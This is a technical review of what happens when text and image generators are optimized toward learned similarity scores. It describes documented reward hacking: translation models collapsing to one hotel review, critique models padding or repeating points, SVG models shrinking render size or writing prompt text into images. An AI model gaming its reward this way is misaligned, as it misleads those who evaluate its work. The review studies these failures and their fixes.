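Reward models for text can also learn to give higher scores to features that people dislike. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites isolates the feature better than comparing a rewrite with the original, because both rewrites have GPT-4o's style. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the answer that each of four reward models scored higher.

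On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with being chosen by people and at +0.36 with being chosen by the reward model. The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of cases, and people in 33.7%. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of cases, and people in 20.9%, so the reward models penalized jargon much less than people did. But people liked list formatting about as much as the reward models did.

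The reward models were all trained on the same set of preference labels. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that set, when only one answer was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models amplify such small imbalances into stronger preferences.

The imbalance for jargon may partly reflect real quality, since an answer with technical terms may also be more knowledgeable, and people could have chosen it for that reason. In the simple model, q and a then rise together in the training data, so a reward model can predict the labels fairly well by giving weight to either. The difference between weighting q and weighting a appears only when a rewrite adds jargon without adding knowledge, and a generator can learn to do the same to increase its reward.

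## What happens when a text generator is optimized towards a text similarity score?

Optimizing a text generator towards a similarity score nearly always raises the score, but the texts improve only while writing better texts is the easiest way to raise it. Researchers have studied this longest in machine translation. Some found that optimizing towards a learned score makes translations more complete, while others got a model that translated a third of its test sentences into the same hotel review. In 2025 and 2026, researchers training language models ran into related problems and added rules to prevent them.

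### Training on BLEURT in 2021

BLEU, for many years the standard score for translations, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Training on BLEU brought little improvement. After learned scores began to match human ratings better than BLEU did, *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) tested one of them, BLEURT, as the reward. The model generated ten candidate translations of each sentence, and BLEURT scored each candidate against the reference. Training then made the best-scoring candidate more likely relative to the worst, until the gap reached a set margin.

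The table shows the scores before and after training. Coverage is how much of the original meaning a translation keeps. The last column gives the percentage of sentences where at least two of three annotators found that coverage had improved or worsened.

| Translation into English from | BLEU | BLEURT | Coverage better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.2 → 28.9 | 0.167 → 0.195 | 23 / 12 |
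| Russian | 34.2 → 33.1 | 0.086 → 0.155 | 25 / 18 |
| Japanese | 28.8 → 20.8 | 0.154 → 0.202 | 22 / 20 |

For Japanese, BLEURT rose by 0.048, or 31%, while BLEU fell by 8 points. The percentage makes the gain sound larger than it was, because BLEURT's zero point is arbitrary. The gain is only a tenth of the standard deviation of BLEURT scores for individual translations. The drop in BLEU is large, but it doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because BLEU also penalizes correct synonyms.

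The human ratings are mixed. Only coverage improved in all three languages. Annotators saw no overall change in fluency, and they rated the trained model better at preserving meaning for German and Russian but worse for Japanese. The comparisons used only 50 sentences per language, and the lead in coverage for Japanese comes from a single sentence. Across all three languages, annotators rated the trained model's coverage better in 23% of cases and worse in 17%, a gap that chance could easily produce.

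Shu and colleagues conclude that the model was not simply exploiting BLEURT with unrealistic text. That seems right for these models, but they all translated into English, where BLEURT later proved harder to exploit.

### Universal translations

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained translation models on six scores, in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. It used minimum risk training, in which the model generates several candidates for each sentence (12 in this study) and learns to raise their average score, weighted by the probability it gives each one. For example, if two candidates score 0.6 and 0.8 and each has a probability of 50%, the average is 0.70. Shifting the probabilities to 20% and 80% raises it to 0.76.

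Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score fell below zero. The model had begun to give the same translation for many different sentences. Its most common output starts "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens – Hotelpersonal weitgehend zuvorkommend bzw. ggf. hilfehilfsbereit", which roughly means that the hotel's location was basically excellent and the staff largely obliging or, where applicable, "helphelpful". A second sentence repeats the praise in other words. This text and a copy that differs by one capital letter made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.

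Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because BLEURT scores it highly against almost any reference. It scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

The model can converge on a universal translation because that text earns a high reward for every sentence in the training data, whereas a correct translation earns one only for its own source sentence. Every training example therefore pushes the model towards the same text, and the model can ignore the source. But BLEURT can reward this text only if the model first generates something like it. The German training data made this likely because it contained many hotel reviews with nearly the same wording.

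Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT doesn't penalize this text because it was also trained on similar data. They did not test this by removing the reviews. The reviews can't be the whole explanation, since the German-to-English model was trained on the same collection and did not collapse. Optimizing for BLEURT severely lowered the other scores only when models translated out of English, which suggests that BLEURT is easier to exploit in other languages.

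Training on BARTScore failed in every language pair. BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and repetitive text is easy to predict. A German-to-English model trained on BARTScore often just repeated "Mallorca!". Training on COMET did not cause this collapse. For English to German, it raised the COMET score by 13% and BLEURT by 2%, but lowered BLEU by 15%.

The English-to-German model took time to collapse when trained on BLEURT. It reached its highest BLEURT score after 5,750 training steps, compared with 100 for the German-to-English model. COMET improved along with BLEURT early in the run, but the researchers kept the version with the highest BLEURT score, which had collapsed. Stopping when a different kind of score began to fall would have avoided this.

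They also found two ways to prevent the collapse during training. One was to give about half the weight to the ordinary training objective, in which the model learns to predict the reference word by word. The other was to average BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, which both give the hotel review a low score. With either combination, the model again gave nearly every test sentence its own translation.

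Different translations aren't necessarily good ones, and no human raters judged the results. The best evidence of improvement is that optimizing for BLEURT and BERTScore together also raised COMET and UniTE, a similar learned score, although neither was part of the reward. But COMET and UniTE are built on the same language model and may miss the same errors, so this is weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be.

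### How minimum Bayes risk decoding exposed COMET's weaknesses

A score can also shape translations without any training. Minimum Bayes risk decoding resembles best-of-n selection, except that it needs no reference. It works in four steps:

1. The translation model generates many translations of the same sentence by random sampling.
2. The score compares each translation with all the others, which stand in for the missing reference.
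3. A program averages the results for each translation.
4. The program outputs the translation with the highest average.

With 100 samples, the average for a translation h is:

average score of h = (1/100) × sum of score(source, h, h′) over all samples h′

Minimum Bayes risk decoding relies on a good translation resembling most of the other plausible ones, and an odd mistake resembling few of them. This works only if the mistake lowers the similarity score. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) uses the method to find mistakes that COMET misses. For a German sentence saying that a musician left his band in 1970, selecting with COMET produced a translation that gave the year as 1980. Selecting with chrF++, a score based mainly on matching character sequences, kept 1970.

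Amrhein and Sennrich then counted such errors in translations between English and German. After they removed false alarms such as "3 pm" for "15:00", 4.4% of numbers were wrong in translations selected with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on more detailed human ratings. Translations selected with either version of COMET also contained altered personal names more often than those selected with chrF++.

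To measure COMET's sensitivity directly, they damaged correct translations in one place and recorded how far the average score fell. For German to English, the 2020 version gave these results:

| Change to the translation | Number | Name | Ordinary noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit or letter replaced | −0.024 | −0.056 | −0.270 |
| Whole item replaced with another | −0.064 | −0.122 | −0.320 |

A single wrong letter in a noun lowers the COMET score more than ten times as much as a single wrong digit. COMET will usually give a higher score to a candidate with the wrong year and no spelling mistakes than to one with the right year and a misspelled noun. The first row is not an entirely fair comparison, because misspelling a noun produces a non-word, whereas changing a digit produces another valid number. But the second row replaces nouns with other real nouns, and the gap is still fivefold.

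The samples used as stand-in references contain errors, which could make COMET less sensitive, so Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with two human translations as references. Every type of change then lowered the score more, but changes to nouns still lowered it about five times as much as changes to numbers. COMET therefore has the same weakness in normal use, although ordinary decoding produces fewer wrong numbers for it to miss.

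Amrhein and Sennrich tried to fix this by retraining COMET on examples of these errors. They altered numbers and names in about 61,000 translations, lowered their human ratings by a fixed penalty, and added them to the 640,000 original examples. With the largest penalty, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of number and name errors than to errors in nouns, but it still reacted too little to a single replaced digit. The translations it selected had more accurate numbers and names than before, but in each language direction, at least one of BLEU and chrF++ did as well or better.

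Adding more altered examples didn't help, so a shortage of data is probably not the whole problem. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect, but did not test, that the language model underlying COMET represents different numbers almost identically, which would make it hard for later training to teach COMET to tell them apart. They also used the same penalty for every kind of error, so a wrong year was penalized no more than a misspelled surname.

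Retraining COMET barely changed how well its rankings of translation systems matched human rankings. A developer who checked only this agreement would have found the original and the corrected COMET about equally good, although they select different translations.

### When the same score selects and evaluates

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it metric interference when developers optimize a system with a score and then evaluate it with the same or a related score. They had a translation model produce 20 candidates per sentence and selected among them by minimum Bayes risk decoding with different scores. The table gives the results for English to Chinese. The first row shows the model's normal output, where it always picks the most probable next token. Higher is better for all four scores. chrF, a simpler form of chrF++, compares only character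 sequences.

| Method of selection | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

Each learned score is highest for the translations selected with it. When translations are selected by COMET score, part of the increase comes from choosing ones that COMET overrates. A gain of more than one COMET point therefore doesn't mean, as it normally would, that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time.

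Pombal and colleagues show that evaluating with a different score, the usual precaution, is not enough when the two scores are related. Selecting translations with BLEURT also made the COMET scores of individual sentences too high compared with their chrF scores, though by less than selecting with COMET did. Language models used as judges had the same problem. Selecting with one of them, Prometheus 2, raised its own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET and chrF scores both fell.

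Human ratings from a 2024 translation competition suggest that differences in wording from the reference may not fully explain the selected translations' lower BLEU and chrF scores. A system that used COMET for selection came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic scores, but human raters did not rank it first. For English to Chinese, its COMET scores were also higher than its human ratings would predict.

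The effect was weaker when a score was used to select the training data instead of the final output. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million. Selecting the examples with COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, instead of at random raised COMET from 76.8 to 79.3 and BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2. Because BLEU is so different from COMET, its gain is good evidence of real improvement. But it doesn't show which learned score is best for selecting data, because each tends to give higher scores to models trained on data selected with it.

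MintAdjust corrects an inflated COMET score by replacing it with a prediction. A statistical model, trained on translations that COMET did not select, predicts a translation's COMET score from its other scores. Suppose ordinary translations with certain other scores average 85 on COMET. If a COMET-selected translation has the same other scores but gets 88 on COMET, MintAdjust replaces the 88 with 85. The method needs no human ratings, but its inputs include related learned scores, which may be inflated too.

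In the main results, MintAdjust improved only modestly on the uncorrected COMET. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely each score matched human judgements of which of two systems was better and how clear the difference was. The uncorrected COMET reached 82.77% and MintAdjust 82.78%. When they compared only the strongest systems, COMET reached 67.8% and MintAdjust 68.5%. Two other learned scores, XCOMET and MetricX, did no better than the uncorrected COMET.

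A version of MintAdjust that learned from all the other systems, and used only scores that compare a translation with a reference, reached 86.6%, which is a more useful gain. But the researchers tried many versions on the same competition data, and the best of many versions usually scores higher on that data than it would on new data.

### Embedding similarity as a reward for language models

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used embedding similarity as a reward to teach Tibetan to Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Ordinary supervised training makes a model imitate reference texts token by token. With little data in the new language, this can make the model forget abilities it already had. Zhang and colleagues expected a reward for meaning to cause less forgetting, because it accepts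 any wording that means the same as the reference.

They first trained the model on 5,000 examples so that it could produce usable text at all. Then they used GRPO with eight candidates per input. The reward compares the embeddings of a candidate and the reference, and ignores similarity up to a threshold τ, set at about the level the model had reached after the first stage:

reward = 0 if similarity ≤ τ, otherwise (similarity − τ) / (1 − τ)

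If τ were 0.5, similarities of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8 would give rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The threshold stops the model from learning from small differences between poor candidates, where the embedding is probably least reliable. But if all eight candidates fall below the threshold, they all get a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing about which is closest in meaning, because GRPO uses only differences in reward within the group.

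The embedding model gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so text that mixes Tibetan and Chinese can also score high. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second reward for outputs written entirely in the right script. The table compares the generator after the first stage, after the similarity reward, and after full supervised training on all the data. CMRC tests reading comprehension in Chinese, a language the generator could already use.

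| Training | Translation: BLEU | Translation: similarity | CMRC after translation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.395 | 0.559 | – |
| Similarity reward | 0.452 | 0.716 | 47.0 |
| Full supervised training | 0.601 | 0.828 | 41.8 |

Training on the similarity reward improved the translations and also raised their BLEU score, which was not part of the reward. But full supervised training produced better translations by every measure, including the similarity score that the other model was trained to raise. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, preferred the supervised model's translations in 59.2% of cases and the similarity-trained model's in 33.5%.

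For headline writing, GPT-5.2 instead preferred the headlines from the model trained on similarity, by 51.2% to 35.1%, although they shared fewer words with the references. This supports the idea that similarity rewards help most when many different wordings are acceptable.

It is less clear that the reward itself reduced the forgetting. The supervised training used a learning rate 40 times higher and went through the data three times instead of once. Smaller updates alone could explain why the model trained with the reward kept more of its Chinese. Zhang and colleagues do not report a supervised run with similarly small updates.

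Zhang and colleagues also tested other rewards for translation. Replacing embedding similarity with BLEU lowered the final similarity from 0.716 to 0.638, but this comparison favours the embedding reward because it measures results by embedding similarity. Combining BLEU and embedding similarity without the check for the right script reached only 0.231, below the 0.559 from before reinforcement learning. Without the check, they often saw Tibetan and Chinese mixed. But a model that had exploited the similarity reward should score high on similarity, so this run looks more like a training failure than reward hacking.

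### Repetition and repeated credit

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer cases of reward hacking. The researchers trained reward models to compare two answers, write a critique and then name the better answer. Because such a model can guess the better answer for bad reasons, they also rewarded critiques that made the same points as a human's. A language model, rather than an embedding, extracted and matched the points in the two critiques.

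Before training, Wang and colleagues tested several versions of this measure on 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or flawed. Recall, the share of the human's points that also appear in the model's critique, was the most accurate version and agreed with 46 of the labels. But when they used recall as the reward, the model learned to produce too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse.

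Recall allows this because it doesn't penalize extra points. Suppose a human makes two points. A critique that makes both has a recall of 1, whether it adds one other point or 18. Precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's, is 0.67 with one extra point and 0.10 with 18. F1, which combines precision and recall as in BERTScore, drops from 0.80 to 0.18.

Wang and colleagues switched to F1, but after long training the model began to repeat identical critiques. They don't explain how this raised the score, but it probably increased precision. If a critique contains one matching point and one wrong one, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If it makes the matching point nine times, and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 0.9 while recall stays at 0.5, so F1 rises to 0.64. The researchers gave a reward only when F1 exceeded 0.5, so repetition alone would earn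 this critique the reward. In response, they instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

With these precautions, the reward for critiques improved a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points compared with training only on the final choice. The researchers also withheld this reward whenever the final choice was wrong, so that resembling a human critique could not make up for a wrong answer. Removing this condition lowered average accuracy.

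In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a rule against repeated credit into their reward from the start. They trained agents on tasks such as finding and moving objects in a simulated household, where the only feedback is whether the whole task succeeded. An attempt that fails at the last step may still contain many correct steps. Their method, SCPO, compares each step of a failed attempt with the steps of a successful attempt at the same task. It compares them with a cross-encoder, a network that reads two texts together and outputs their similarity.

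A step earns credit only if it is similar enough to a step in the successful attempt and that step comes later than every step already credited. If the successful attempt includes opening a drawer once, an agent that opens the drawer five times gets credit once. The credit does not affect whether the agent's attempt counts as a success.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SCPO succeeded on 93.7% of the household tasks, compared with 86.7% for the method it extends. Allowing repeated credit reduced success to 90.1%. This drop is weak evidence for the rule against repeated credit, because it is slightly smaller than the standard deviation across the three SCPO training runs (4.1 points). The evidence is stronger on the harder tasks. Without the rule, success fell from 90.9% to 77.8% on tasks that require moving two objects, and from 88.6% to 66.5% on tasks that involve examining an object.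 The original method scored 76.4% and 67.5% on these tasks, so the similarity reward seems to have helped on them only when the agent could not earn repeated credit.

In preliminary tests, SCPO did not clearly improve performance on mathematics or programming. Xu and colleagues believe the cross-encoder can't reliably distinguish a correct step in a derivation from a slightly wrong one. COMET has the same difficulty with numbers, where a small difference in the text can be a serious error.

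A text generator can also exploit a similarity reward by copying. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a system that learns to write social media posts by comparing each draft with earlier posts. For each earlier post, the system multiplies its similarity to the draft by its success, and the highest product is the reward. An exact copy of the most successful post would therefore earn the maximum. Krishnan and Evans added penalties for echoing and repetition, but have not yet published a full evaluation.

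### When similarity rewards for text have helped

Similarity rewards have worked best when a closer match in meaning was a real improvement and something else limited how the model could earn the reward. In translation, the word-by-word objective or a second score kept the model from settling on one text. A correct final choice still counted separately for the critiques, as did a completed task for the household tasks. Training on COMET alone caused no collapse, so such a limit was not always necessary. However, the effect of that training on BLEU leaves it unclear how much the translations improved.

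When models could earn more reward without matching the reference more closely, they did so through a universal translation, surplus points or repetition. These failures are easy to notice in the outputs, but wrong numbers are less obvious because the text remains fluent. If wrong numbers don't lower the score during selection, they won't lower it during evaluation either. A similarity reward is therefore better suited to headlines than to dosages or dates, unless a separate check covers the details that must be exact.

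## What happens when a model is rewarded for resembling a reference image?

When a model is rewarded for producing images that resemble a reference image, it can often get a higher reward by copying that image. This is a problem in personalized generation, where the model must draw a given subject in a new scene, because a copy leaves out the new scene. Similarity rewards have made personalized images follow their prompts less closely. In image-to-code generation, where a model writes code that a program renders as a picture, the goal is an exact copy of the target, and similarity rewards have greatly improved these models.

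### Why copying earns a high score

Researchers usually compute three scores for a personalized image: its DINO similarity to the reference photograph, its CLIP similarity to that photograph, and its CLIP similarity to the prompt, called text alignment here. The two image scores normally compare whole pictures, so they also depend on the background, pose and lighting, which the prompt often requires the model to change.

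Suppose the reference image shows a cat on a sofa and the prompt asks for this cat on a beach. With invented numbers, a correct image might score 0.80 for image similarity and 0.30 for text alignment, while a near copy of the reference might score 0.95 and 0.22. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, the near copy gets the higher reward, 1.17 compared with 1.10. Its text alignment is only somewhat lower because it still shows a cat.

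This example depends on image similarity varying more than text alignment. Some versions of GRPO remove that difference by standardizing each reward within the group before adding them. Training may still favor copying because it is easier to learn. The generator receives the reference as an input, so reproducing more of it raises image similarity for every prompt, while text alignment requires a new scene for each prompt. This explanation is an inference, but a translation model rewarded with BLEURT similarly converged on one hotel review.

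### Rewards that compare whole images

*Powerful and Flexible* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) added a DINO reward to two methods that adapt a generator to a subject from four to six photographs. DreamBooth tunes the whole diffusion model, while Custom Diffusion tunes only a small part of it. With the reward, DreamBooth's DINO similarity rose from 0.694 to 0.723, but its text alignment fell from 0.282 to 0.270. Custom Diffusion's scores barely changed, and its DINO similarity fell slightly, from 0.649 to 0.640.

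Another reward in the same study compared the predicted final image with the photograph but didn't use DINO or CLIP. It raised DreamBooth's DINO similarity to 0.738 and lowered text alignment to 0.269, so the trade-off isn't specific to rewards that use DINO.

Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Synergy*, compared several pairs of rewards on UNO, a generator that takes a reference photograph and a prompt. In each pair, one reward scored how well the image kept the subject's identity, and the other scored how well it matched the prompt. For three of the pairs, a general vision-language model gave both scores.

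The researchers also tested how well each reward agreed with people. Three annotators rated 200 generated images from 0 to 5 for identity and prompt match. The table gives each reward's rank correlation with these ratings, followed by the scores of the trained generator.

| Rewards (identity + prompt) | Correlation: identity | Correlation: prompt | DINO similarity | CLIP image similarity | Text alignment |
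|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 0.760 | 0.835 | 0.304 |
| CLIP image + CLIP text | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.832 | 0.849 | 0.213 |
| DINO + CLIP text | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.731 | 0.782 | 0.287 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.678 | 0.732 | 0.281 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.803 | 0.842 | 0.315 |
| DINO on the segmented subject + HPSv3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.812 | 0.862 | 0.301 |

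With the two CLIP rewards, both image scores rose and text alignment fell by almost a third. Copying the reference image would produce this pattern, though the scores don't measure copying directly. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the weak agreement between CLIP's scores and human judgement, but this can't fully explain it, because text alignment is also a CLIP score and was one of the two rewards. The generator seems to have traded some text alignment for a higher image reward.

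In the run with whole-image DINO, every score fell, including the DINO similarity that the reward was meant to raise, so this failure looks more like unsuccessful training than reward hacking. Agreement with people is only a rough guide to how well a reward will work. The two combinations that agreed best with the annotators gave the best overall results, but DINO agreed with the annotators on identity slightly better than GPT-4o did and still produced a worse generator.

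### Rewarding only the subject

For the last row of the table, a program isolated the subject in both images before DINO compared them, so copying the background did not increase the reward. The generator trained with this reward had higher image similarity than the untrained UNO and nearly the same text alignment. In a separate comparison of 200 pairs of images, annotators preferred it to UNO on identity by 54% to 21%, and on a combined question about prompt and visual quality by 50% to 22%.

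These results don't isolate the effect of segmentation, because the researchers replaced the CLIP text reward with HPSv3 in the same run. The run with Gemini used no segmentation and reached the highest text alignment.

How the rewards were combined also mattered. In a sample of 300 groups of 12 images, about half of the images were above their group's average on one reward and below it on the other. A plain sum can still favour such an image, so Huang and colleagues add a term that depends on the product of the two standardized rewards:

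combined reward = w₁ × identity + w₂ × prompt + 0.5 × tanh(identity × prompt)

The tanh function keeps the extra term between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose a near copy scores 1.5 on identity and −1 on the prompt, and both weights are 0.5. The plain sum is 0.25, so training would make this image more likely. The extra term is −0.45, which lowers the total to −0.20 and makes it less likely. (If an image is below average on both rewards, the method subtracts the extra term instead, so that the image doesn't gain from it.)

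The weights also change as the image forms. The prompt gets 70% of the weight in the early denoising steps, which determine the layout, and 30% in the late steps, which add detail. Text alignment fell to 0.278 when the researchers kept the weights equal throughout, and to 0.272 when they gave the prompt all the weight at first and none at the end. Segmentation alone therefore did not prevent the drop in text alignment. Using preference labels instead of a direct reward did not prevent it either. When Huang and colleagues applied the preference-based method of Miao and colleagues to UNO, its text alignment fell to 0.237.

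One reason may be that prompts often change the subject itself. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the prompt is for a cat in a police outfit. Even with the background removed, a cat in uniform resembles the reference less than the same cat without the uniform.

Segmentation also requires a reliable outline of the subject in every generated image. *CRAFT* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes this outline from the generator's own attention, which indicates where the generator is using the reference subject in the new image. The identity reward applies only inside the outline. A second reward encourages the generator to draw on the subject of the reference photograph and not its background, which discourages background copying at an earlier stage. Training also includes rewards for prompt match and aesthetics, so good overall results wouldn't show how much the outline contributes.

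### Rewarding identity without the same pose

A segmented reward can still favour the pose and viewpoint of the reference. *DivRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens even with VSM, an identity score designed to tolerate changes of pose. VSM matches points on the generated image with points on the reference that show the same part of the subject, such as an ear, wherever that part appears in the picture. The score is the share of matched points that also look alike.

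Copying was measured in two ways. The first is the overlap between the outlines of the two images' subjects after scaling them to the same size. The second, nSSM, uses a table of the similarities between every pair of patches within an image, which reflects the image's layout. nSSM equals 1 minus the correlation between the two images' tables, so an exact copy scores 0.

| Reward for Flux-Kontext | DINO similarity | Identity (VSM) | Outline overlap | Layout difference (nSSM) | Text alignment |
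|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.594 | 0.605 | 0.694 | 0.659 | 0.283 |
| Identity only | 0.670 | 0.688 | 0.757 | 0.608 | 0.278 |
| Layout difference only | 0.520 | 0.562 | 0.634 | 0.704 | 0.287 |
| Both | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.694 | 0.689 | 0.279 |

Rewarding identity alone made the outlines and layouts of the generated images more like the reference. This is the most direct evidence of copying in these studies, and it shows that using a similarity measure that tolerates new poses is not enough to prevent it. Two images of a dog are probably easier to match in fine detail when the dog stands the same way in both. In some cases, the generator also kept the reference's visual style when the prompt asked for another.

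Rewarding only a difference in layout caused the opposite problem, because an image of a different dog can earn a high reward. Wang and colleagues found that the generator could also raise this reward by adding fine texture instead of changing the pose. Averaging neighbouring patches before the comparison reduced these artifacts.

To combine the two aims, they first train on layout difference alone, then add a penalty for images whose identity score is below 0.5:

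reward = nSSM − 5 × (0.5 − VSM)²

The reward is the image's layout difference from the reference, minus a penalty if its identity score is below 0.5. A copy gets 0, however well it preserves the subject, because its layout is the same. A dog in a new pose with a layout difference of 0.7 and an identity score of 0.55 gets the full 0.7. A different dog with a layout difference of 0.8 and an identity score of 0.2 gets 0.8 − 0.45, or 0.35. Raising the identity score above 0.5 adds no reward, which largely removes the incentive to copy. Simple weighted sums of the two scores did not improve both identity and diversity.

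The improvement over the untrained Flux-Kontext was small. Layout difference rose by 0.030, identity barely changed and outline overlap didn't change. The result also depended on the settings. Raising the identity threshold to 0.7 should have protected identity more, but DINO similarity fell to 0.560. The results show that the method makes layouts somewhat more varied with little loss of identity, but they are weaker evidence that both can improve together.

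### Similarity rewards for drawing code

In image-to-code generation, the prompt is the target picture itself, so resemblance doesn't compete with another instruction. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* trained models to write SVG, a format that describes a picture as shapes, lines and colours. Its main similarity rewards are:

- A pixel reward, which standardizes the pixel values of both images and subtracts their mean squared difference from 1. The lowest possible value is −1.
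- DreamSim on the full pictures.
- DreamSim on edge images, which first reduces both pictures to their outlines. This emphasizes shape and makes the reward insensitive to colour and texture.

The researchers also used a pixel reward on edge images and a reward for short code. For standardized images, the mean squared difference is 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between their pixels, so the pixel reward equals 2r − 1. A correlation of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.8. Standardization removes uniform changes in brightness or contrast, so they don't affect the reward.

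The researchers compared the rewards by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write SVG from examples. The table shows each run's best results on a set of difficult pictures. Lower values are better for pixel error and LPIPS.

| Reward | Pixel error | LPIPS | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.48 | 17.44 | 92.60 |
| Pixel | 4.77 | 10.90 | 95.85 |
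| Pixel, edge images | 4.60 | 10.95 | 95.60 |
| Both pixel rewards | 4.50 | 10.95 | 95.65 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 11.30 | 95.90 |
| DreamSim, edge images | 4.85 | 11.35 | 96.00 |
| All rewards, including short code | 4.55 | 10.75 | 96.00 |

Using any of the rewards improved the scores far more than switching from one to another. Replacing the pixel reward with DreamSim raised DINO similarity by only 0.05 points and slightly worsened the other two scores. DINO similarity is also a favourable test for DreamSim, which includes a DINO network. The edge version raised DINO similarity by another 0.10 points. The full combination scored 0.35 points higher on DINO similarity than the two pixel rewards together, and its LPIPS was 0.20 lower.

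The researchers conclude that the full combination works best and that DreamSim speeds up learning when added to the pixel rewards. The final scores support only a small advantage, and the study does not report how much they would vary between repeated runs. The starting model's pixel error is given as 9.48 in the main results but 7.48 in this comparison, although its other scores are identical. One of the two figures is probably a misprint, but the improvement is large with either.

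The models also learned to raise the reward without drawing better. One set its drawing's size to a single unit, so the program rendered the drawing at a tiny resolution and shrank the target to match. Both images lost most of their detail and looked alike. The researchers fixed this by always rendering at the target's size. In a related task, where the model draws from a written prompt and CLIP scores the result, the model wrote the prompt's words into the picture. The researchers then removed text before rendering and added a vision-language model as a judge.

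### A pixel reward for each drawing command

Kaduri and colleagues trained OmniSVG-4B, another model that writes SVG, with the same standardized pixel reward but without DreamSim. As in their work on scientific diagrams, they scored the picture after every drawing command as well as at the end. If the score goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.4, the first command earns 0.3 and the second loses 0.1. The method passes part of each gain or loss back to earlier code, with less going to code further back.

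On a benchmark of illustrations, the untrained model had a DINO similarity of 85.5. Training on the final pixel reward alone raised this to 92.9, and adding the reward for each command raised it to 97.5. People preferred the pictures from the model trained with both rewards to those from the model trained on the final reward alone in 74% of comparisons. A pixel reward can therefore produce large gains in both learned similarity and human judgement, even when the reward includes no learned measure.

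This does not show that pixel distance is a better reward than DreamSim, because the two SVG studies used different models and test pictures, and Kaduri and colleagues did not train a version with DreamSim. Their own comparison shows the benefit of more frequent feedback, which developers could also combine with DreamSim.

Unlike DreamSim, the pixel reward counts every pixel equally, so a missing main subject that covers 2% of the picture may cost little.

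### Whether DreamSim's foreground weighting affects the trained model

None of these studies measured whether DreamSim's extra weight on the foreground changes what a model learns. Only the first SVG study trained with DreamSim, and it scored whole pictures without separating foreground from background. The claim that a model trained with DreamSim would draw main objects more carefully than backgrounds is therefore an inference.

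Wickrema and colleagues found that DreamSim's score falls further when damage is in the foreground than in the background. If two candidate drawings have equally large errors, one in the main object and the other in the background, DreamSim should usually give the second a higher reward, and GRPO would make drawings like it more likely.

However, an exact copy gets the highest reward no matter how DreamSim weights the regions. The weighting can matter only while the model makes errors, for example when a picture is too complex to reproduce or a reward for short code limits how much the model can draw. Many SVG pictures are icons on plain backgrounds, so there is little background to get wrong. The edge and pixel rewards would further weaken the effect of this weighting.

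An experiment could test the link by training copies of one SVG model with different rewards and otherwise identical settings. One copy would use DreamSim, another the pixel reward, and a third DreamSim scores shuffled among the candidates, to show what training does without useful feedback. The target pictures should have a labelled main object and a detailed background that cover equal areas and need about the same amount of code to draw. Some objects should appear as the main subject in one picture and as part of the background in another, because some objects are harder to draw than others.

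After training, the researchers would measure errors in the two regions separately, using pixel error and human ratings. If the weighting carries over, the DreamSim copy should have a larger gap between background and foreground errors than the pixel copy, even when their total errors are equal. They would need several runs with each reward, because the existing SVG results differ so little between rewards.

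## What happens when an image generator is rewarded by a score fitted to human choices?

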